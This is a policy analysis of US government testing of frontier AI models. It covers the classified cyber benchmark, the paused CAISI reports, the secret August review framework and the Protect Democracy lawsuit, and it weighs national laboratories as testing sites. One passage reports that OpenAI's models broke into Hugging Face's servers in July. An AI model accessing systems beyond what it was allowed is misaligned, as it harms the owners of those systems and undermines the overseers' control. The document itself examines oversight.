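Without cleared staff, a developer may not learn how its own model performed. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to receive their scores on the classified cyber benchmark but warns that staff without clearances may not. Large companies can afford to hire cleared staff and maintain a facility clearance, so relying on cleared staff favours them over start-ups.

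### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Those reports were the most public route for test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, lists the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who gave the instruction. The White House and CAISI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

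The reported reason was growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies. During the pause, it could therefore still tell a developer about a problem, but customers, outside researchers and rival developers could not read about it.

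Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its new role, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's public work on Chinese models, such as its May assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

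The argument for a pause is much stronger for some models than for others. If testers find that an unreleased American model can break into hospital networks, they have good reason to say nothing until the developer has fixed the problem. But anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so attackers can discover its abilities for themselves. A public report on such a model mostly helps the small business that is deciding whether to use it and probably cannot afford to test it.

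CAISSI still publishes, but it now seems to release methods more readily than results. It worked with the NSA on October's guidance about AI incidents, helped with DualChem and published the November draft on uplift. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, so at least one assessment of a Chinese model became known after the May report on DeepSeek. But no public CAISSI assessment of a new American model appears to have followed the reported order.

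Britain has continued to publish the kinds of results that the US government appears to be withholding, such as those from AISI's Zero Energy tests. American companies can read these too.

### The August framework

The government soon began withholding the rules for testing as well as the results. On 3 August 2026, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework under the June order was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone".

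The following day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies discussed the framework at the White House. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies attended the briefing itself. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

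The public knows about the framework's contents through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible.

Under that last rule, testers examine nearly the same product that the public will get, but the developer has little time to act on the results. If testers report a serious fault on day 25 of a 30-day review, the company has to delay the launch, rush a repair or release the model with the fault.

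Another reported rule could make repairs even harder. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log all access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, an engineer who hears about a fault may have trouble reproducing it. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company's own use of a dangerous model before release is a risk that many earlier proposals ignored. Publishing the text would show whether the rule makes an exception for repairs.

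Some developers who publish their models' weights do not know whether they may submit a model for government testing. They fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Being excluded might also help these developers by sparing them a review, but they can't plan for either outcome without seeing the rules.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tested OpenAI's models in December with their safeguards disabled, which suggests that the framework does not forbid all such sharing.

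### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. On 1 September it sued them. It said its request did not cover classified information or the cyber benchmark and its thresholds. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

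By mid-September, the government had handed over 132 pages in its first response, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the identity of the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

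On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came with an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out what was in it:

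| Withheld records | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

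By law, the national security ground protects only information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order, but the White House official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, only some passages may be classified, or officials may have classified the text later. Obama's order allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to take part in or direct the decision.

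The letter's warning of "grave damage" to national security is also worded unusually, since Obama's order uses "serious" damage for Secret information and "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret.

If the framework was already classified when companies reviewed it on 4 August, everyone who read it had to hold a clearance and have a need to know. Press accounts of the meeting mention neither. The messages naming trusted partners raise the same doubt about classification, because most were emails, and nobody may send classified information through ordinary email.

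The government also says it cannot release any part of the 60 pages separately. This is plausible for a list of names but harder to believe of a seven-page set of rules, which must contain some sentences about deadlines or paperwork. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but a judge can inspect the pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them by early November.

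### How far the case for secrecy goes

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Hickok, a critic of the order, gives the best reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted early access to a powerful hacking model could use it to pick the company with the weakest defences. Developers who voluntarily hand over customer lists may also stop doing so if they expect the lists to be published.

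These reasons explain why the public can't see the benchmark's tasks, its threshold or the partners' names, but not why it can't read the procedure for submitting a model. Protect Democracy therefore has a much stronger claim to the framework's text than to the list of partners.

The developers' own openness also weakens the case for secrecy. OpenAI has publicly given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so the government would reveal little by confirming that the model is dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research released their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that evaluators now working on this kind of failure cannot know whether the government tests for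 it.

Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman's complaint that developers cannot contest a label based on a benchmark they cannot see. Officials could give them a way to object without publishing anything. They could tell a company which broad ability triggered the label, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended networks, so that the company could compare that with its own tests. If it still disagreed, cleared specialists from outside the NSA could repeat the scoring and report only whether they got the same result. CAISSI would be a natural choice if it had enough cleared staff.

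Government auditors could also check the benchmark in secret for mistakes like the router error in Zero Energy. Hickok notes that the order gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summaries for Congress.

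## Whether national laboratories remove the delays

A national laboratory could give a new AI testing programme cleared weapons experts and secure buildings from the first day. But most of the AI researchers the programme hired would still wait months for clearances, and the laboratory's entry rules would keep out some of the people who know the model best. The time saved therefore depends mainly on who is needed for the test.

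### What the laboratories already have

Contractors run three nuclear weapons laboratories for NNSA: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Livermore had 9,340 employees on 1 October 2025, according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). Los Alamos says it employed 16,487 people in fiscal year 2025. Neither figure shows how many hold a Q clearance, and Livermore's includes students. But if only one in a hundred of these employees could judge a model's answers about weapons, the two laboratories would have about 258 such employees. AISI puts its whole technical staff at "more than 100".

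A national laboratory can start evaluating a model on the first day of a 30-day test window. It already has physicists who can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and a building where they are allowed to discuss and record their assessment. A new office would first have to find such a physicist, accredit a room and get a computer approved.

Livermore also has expertise beyond nuclear weapons, including a forensic science centre and a Select Agent Center (select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they are dangerous). A laboratory could grade answers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at one site, including answers from the classified chemical and biological tests that no agency publicly leads.

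The laboratories have plenty of computing power too. Livermore's machines have a combined peak of more than three billion billion calculations per second. Most of that comes from El Capitan, which Livermore describes as the world's top-ranked supercomputer. Los Alamos has already run OpenAI's o3 on a classified machine.

Other agencies can pay a national laboratory for help. In fiscal year 2025, Livermore spent $449 million, or 13 percent of its operating costs, on work for outside sponsors, with most of the money coming from the Department of Defense. CAISI or the NSA could presumably pay for AI tests too. But even if CAISI spent its entire $10 million budget at Livermore, it would be a minor customer, and the laboratory would have little commercial reason to put its tests first.

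The laboratories have more freedom than a government office to decide whom they hire and what they pay. Most are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which contractors run to do long-term research for an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 FFRDCs and lists recruiting and keeping technical experts among their presumed advantages. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that an FFRDC can compete with industry for staff, whereas federal pay is capped and top AI researchers can earn five times the cap or more.

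The laboratories are free to pay more, but they still need the money to do so. Los Alamos paid $2.04 billion in salaries in fiscal year 2025, an average of about $124,000 per employee. That average covers every kind of job, but an AI researcher who expected several times as much would still be unusually expensive for the laboratory.

### A short record of testing AI

The laboratories have published much less about testing AI for danger than their resources would suggest. Their best-known contribution is the filter for nuclear conversations with Claude, which Anthropic developed with NNSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories. Ten laboratories also joined the TRAINS Taskforce when it began in 2024. There is no public count of the models their scientists have tested or of the scientists who took part.

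The laboratories' public work with AI is mostly using it for research. Los Alamos installed o3 for that purpose, and Anthropic says Livermore has introduced Claude. Anthropic has also joined the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI, in a partnership that could reach all 17 of the department's laboratories.

This experience helps, because a physicist who uses a model every day learns where its physics goes wrong. But the physicist is not scoring answers against a threshold or trying to get around safeguards. The Claude project took more than a year, so it does not show that a laboratory can work quickly either. The belief that laboratories could finish a test in 30 days is based on their people and buildings, and no public example yet confirms it.

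### Liu's proposal for outside assessors

Mingyan Liu makes a similar case for a different set of institutions in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). Liu criticizes the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 because the director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no experts outside the process can catch mistakes. Liu wants the Department of Defense to designate existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors.

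The suggested centers are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already work on AI and cybersecurity with the agencies that run the benchmark. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

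Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

This is a good idea for cyber tests. The assessors would need Q clearances only if a test involved nuclear weapons data, and they could check the benchmark before any new model arrived, without using any of the 30 days. If they had to review every model, they would have to work within the same short window as the NSA.

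The centers would be independent of the developers but not of the Department of Defense. The department sponsors them and also includes the NSA, so they would be checking their own sponsor's benchmark. The proposal also does little for nuclear tests, because none of the four centers designs nuclear weapons.

### New AI researchers still need clearances

A laboratory that wants experts on frontier models has to recruit them from companies and universities, where most people have never needed a clearance. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory states in one advertisement for a job requiring a Q clearance that it will start the federal background investigation after it selects a candidate, who then has to wait for the clearance like anyone else.

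Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory avoids the wait for some jobs by requiring an active Q clearance, or an active Top Secret clearance from another agency, at the time of hiring. This works for occupations with many cleared candidates, but it would probably exclude most of the AI researchers a testing team wants.

The drug rules may deter some recruits. Everyone with an L or Q clearance at Livermore is subject to random drug tests. A new recruit at Los Alamos National Laboratory who tests positive for marijuana loses the job, even if they used it before receiving the offer, according to the lab's job advertisement *Operations Support Specialist 2*. New Mexico and other states have legalised marijuana, but federal law still prohibits it.

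### Energy Department and intelligence clearances

Fully assessing whether a model could help a particular foreign nuclear programme requires someone with access to both the weapons data needed to check the model's answers and the intelligence on where that programme is stuck. A Los Alamos physicist with a Q clearance can judge the model's physics but may not read the intelligence, because a Q clearance does not include access to SCI. An NSA analyst with a Top Secret clearance and SCI access can read the intelligence but not the weapons data.

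Under reciprocity, the analyst should not need a new background investigation for a Q clearance, but the Department of Energy must still grant its own access. Livermore is willing to hire people with active Top Secret clearances, which is consistent with that policy.

To move the other way, the physicist needs SCI approval, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. A manager who wants people with both kinds of access should start the paperwork as soon as a specific test justifies it.

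Even a Q clearance does not give access to all nuclear weapons data. Sigma categories are subdivisions of that data with their own access controls. Another job advertisement, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Sigma Processor and Verifier (Security Specialist 1)*, calls for "Sigma access" in addition to an active Q. A laboratory with thousands of Q holders may therefore have far fewer people who can grade an answer about one sensitive part of a weapon.

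### Who may enter the site

*Freedom of Information Act Analyst 4 (FOIA Analyst 4)*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory job advertisement, states that federal law bars citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who are not permanent residents of the United States from entering facilities that support the work of the national security laboratories. The rule also covers people from Hong Kong and Macau.

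Limits on who may enter a national laboratory can affect an AI developer's staff as well as the testing team. For example, an engineer from China working in California on a temporary visa may have built the part of the model that fails on a computer at Los Alamos. The engineer could not come to the laboratory to repair it, even if the repair involved no secrets. The developer would have to send a colleague or advise remotely.

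A green card exempts its holder from this ban but does not make them eligible for a clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. The ban does not cover British citizens, but a British researcher from AISI would still need special permission to join the secret part of a test.

The government has reason to be careful about visitors to the Department of Energy's laboratories. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-45*, a senator described the laboratories as a prime target for espionage. An unreleased AI model there would give foreign spies another reason to target them.

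### Weapons work comes first

The laboratories exist mainly to design nuclear weapons and keep them working, and they are unusually busy. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) quotes NNSA officials as saying that, with the current modernisation effort, the agency is the busiest it has been in three decades. NNSA is running five weapon modernisation programmes at once.

NNSA also does not know how many scientists it needs. Its sites estimated that, over the next 20 years, extra scientific and technical staff alone would cost $1.2 billion a year above existing plans. This was more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and buildings together. Officials considered the estimates unreliable and did not use them. GAO reports that NNSA plans to finish a full analysis by December 2027. Until then, NNSA has no firm basis for deciding how many weapons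 experts it can lend to AI testing.

The laboratories' AI specialists have other work. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 Genesis Mission projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Someone who can run a large model on a laboratory supercomputer would be useful both to those projects and to a testing team.

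If the existing rooms and computers are full, new buildings will not help soon. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that the combined delay on NNSA's largest projects under way had grown from 9 years in 2023 to 30 years in June 2025. The 30 years are spread across 16 projects, and two buildings for processing uranium account for 40 percent of them. Converting an office into a secure room would be much simpler, but a new computing centre would be closer in scale to the delayed projects. Los Alamos preliminarily estimates that one would cost $500 million to $680 million.

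NNSA has lost nearly 12 percent of its federal staff, who supervise the laboratories. A second audit, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the staff fell by 236 from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025. GAO's two reports put the number of contractor employees at about 59,000 and about 70,000. The laboratories' scientists are among these contractors, so the cut in federal staff does not mean that fewer weapons experts are available to grade a model's answers.

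Staff losses at NNSA could still slow a testing programme, because a federal official has to approve a site's security plan and accept the remaining risk. *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post on GAO's October audit, reports that NNSA hired 35 people over four quarters in which 256 left. It also reports that the office that supervises Los Alamos lost about 18 percent of its staff, and that an office GAO did not name lost about 40 percent of the staff who oversee nuclear security. NNSA has already cut back its oversight of nuclear material security, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). These losses would probably slow approvals for new classified work, though the staffing figures do not measure approval times.

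### What a laboratory changes, approval by approval

The table compares a laboratory with a new organisation that has no secure site of its own.

| Approval or permission | Effect of a laboratory site | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited room | Removed | The laboratory has secure buildings, if one has space |
| Facility clearance | Removed | The laboratory's contractor already does classified work |
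| Clearances for weapons experts | Removed | They already hold Q clearances |
| Clearances for new AI researchers | Unchanged | The investigation starts after the laboratory selects them |
| SCI access | Unchanged | A Q clearance does not include it |
| Agreement with the developer | Unchanged | The developer must still choose to provide the model |
| Authorization to operate | Unchanged | Officials must still approve a first model and its software, even on an existing computer |
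| Review before results leave | Unchanged | Secret findings need a reviewer wherever the test takes place |
| Restricted Data access for outside testers | Added for non-nuclear tests | Testers may need it to work in areas that hold weapons data |
| Entry for developers' staff and foreign researchers | Added | Federal law bars some nationalities from the site |
| A share of staff and computer time | Added | Weapons work has the first claim |

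Some approvals take much longer than others, so counting the rows would be misleading. A new contractor could wait eight months or more for a facility clearance, while an outside tester who already has a Top Secret clearance may face only paperwork. The entry rule doesn't delay most people, but an engineer it bars can't enter unless their immigration status changes.

### A team of 40

Suppose NNSA approves a nuclear testing programme at a laboratory on 4 January 2027. The team has 25 weapons experts from the laboratory and 15 AI researchers from outside. The example makes these assumptions:

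1. All 25 experts hold active Q clearances, and their managers release them immediately.
2. All 15 researchers are US citizens who have never held a clearance.
3. Recruitment takes 60 days, and the clearance process starts when it ends.
4. A Q clearance takes either 105 days, the Department of Energy's average in early 2022, or 243 days, the recent average for a Top Secret clearance among defence contractors' staff.
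5. An accredited room is free.
6. Getting the first model running on a classified computer takes 210 days from the start, as it did at Los Alamos.

| Milestone in 2027 | If a Q takes 105 days | If a Q takes 243 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons experts and room ready | 4 January | 4 January |
| AI researchers hired | 5 March | 5 March |
| AI researchers cleared | 18 June | 3 November |
| Model running on a classified computer | 2 August | 2 August |
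| Whole team can test the model in secret | 2 August | 3 November |

The computer is the last thing to be ready if clearances take the shorter time, and the researchers' clearances are last if they take the longer time. The experts and the room are ready months earlier in both cases, so having more of either would not lead to an earlier start.

The first assumption is generous because the laboratories are busy. If managers did not release the experts until the autumn, weapons work could determine the start date instead. The sixth assumption may be too pessimistic for a laboratory that already runs an earlier model from the same developer. If the new model took only a month to install, the whole team could start on 18 June or 3 November, and clearances would determine the date in both cases.

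The whole team would probably start later than these averages suggest, because it has to wait for its slowest member. If each of the 15 researchers has a one in ten chance of being among the slowest tenth of applicants, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one will be. Investigations for that group recently averaged about seven months, not including the time needed to decide whether to grant the clearance. A sensible manager would start work with the first five or six researchers cleared.

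Hiring a few people who are already cleared would help more than speeding up the paperwork. If three of the 15 arrived with active Top Secret clearances and the department accepted their background investigations, those three might well have Q clearances by August. The team could then start when the computer was ready, with three people who understood the model and 25 who understood weapons.

Useful work can also begin much sooner than August. From 5 March, the uncleared researchers can run the model outside the secure building and send its answers in for the weapons experts to grade. The laboratory could have its first secret results in March, about five months before the model runs on a classified computer.

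### Three ways to divide the work

The government could put all testing in a laboratory, put all of it in a new civilian body, or leave open tests in a civilian body and send only the secret part to a laboratory. The new body could be a Commerce Department FFRDC of the kind that Federation of American Scientists proposes. For the divided arrangement, CAISSI could do the open work. The approvals are the same as in the earlier table:

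| Approval or permission | All in a laboratory | All in a new civilian body | Open tests in a civilian body, secret part in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited room | In place | Needed | In place |
| Facility clearance | In place | Needed if a contractor runs the body | In place |
| Clearances for weapons experts | In place | May transfer, if the experts agree to move | In place |
| Clearances for new AI researchers | Needed for most of the team | Needed for everyone on secret tests | Needed for a few |
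| SCI access | Needed if the test uses intelligence | Needed if the test uses intelligence | Needed if the test uses intelligence, but for fewer people |
| Agreement with the developer | Needed | Needed | CAISSI's agreements may already cover it |
| Authorization to operate | Needed | Needed for a new system | Needed only if the model must run in secret |
| Review before results leave | Needed for secret findings | Needed for secret findings | Needed for secret findings |
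| Restricted Data access for outside testers | Often needed | Needed for nuclear tests | Needed for the few who join secret work |
| Entry for developers' staff and foreign researchers | Restricted for the whole test | Open areas can admit them | Restricted for the secret part only |
| A share of staff and computer time | Large | None from a laboratory | Small, but at short notice |

Testing entirely inside a national laboratory makes most sense for nuclear weapon design, because an expert's follow-up questions can themselves reveal secrets. The expert, the model and anyone advising on how to question the model therefore have to be in the same secure place.

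The same arrangement creates needless trouble for cyber tests. AISI tested models on Zero Energy without a weapons laboratory, and researchers can also do much chemical and biological testing in the open. Moving such work into a weapons laboratory would exclude foreign researchers from tests that contain no secrets. If a cyber test does need secrets, the NSA or one of Liu's suggested centers probably has more relevant experts than a weapons laboratory.

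A new civilian body could set its own priorities and would not have to compete with warhead programs for staff, but it would be the slowest option for classified work. If a contractor ran it, its managers would wait eight months for Top Secret clearances, at the contractor average, before the body could complete its facility clearance. It would also have to get a room accredited and a computer approved, and hire or borrow weapons experts from the laboratories.

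Dividing the work requires the least from the laboratories. If ten new models a year need secret grading, and five weapons experts spend three days on each, the grading takes 150 working days a year, less than one full-time job. The 25 full-time experts in the staffing example, each working about 220 days a year, would work a total of 5,500 days.

The handover between the two sites is the weak point, because a civilian tester who does not know which answers matter may record too little detail for the weapons expert to judge them. A few cleared people who regularly work at both sites could reduce this problem by designing the unclassified questions with the classified ones in mind.

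A laboratory can also contribute knowledge before it receives a model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a common scale of AI hazards and publish it within six months. Weapons experts could help decide in advance which abilities are dangerous, and civilian testers could then apply the unclassified part of the scale to each new model. Officials would have to keep some details out of the published version, for the same reasons they classify the cyber benchmark.

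The divided arrangement depends on a laboratory responding quickly. If its managers start looking for experts only after a model arrives, the 30 days could end before anyone has graded any of the model's answers. CAISI and the laboratory would need a standing agreement that names the experts, reserves their time and funds it even in months without a new model. For nuclear tests, they would also need to keep a small cleared team and an approved computer ready at the laboratory for questions that nobody can ask outside it.
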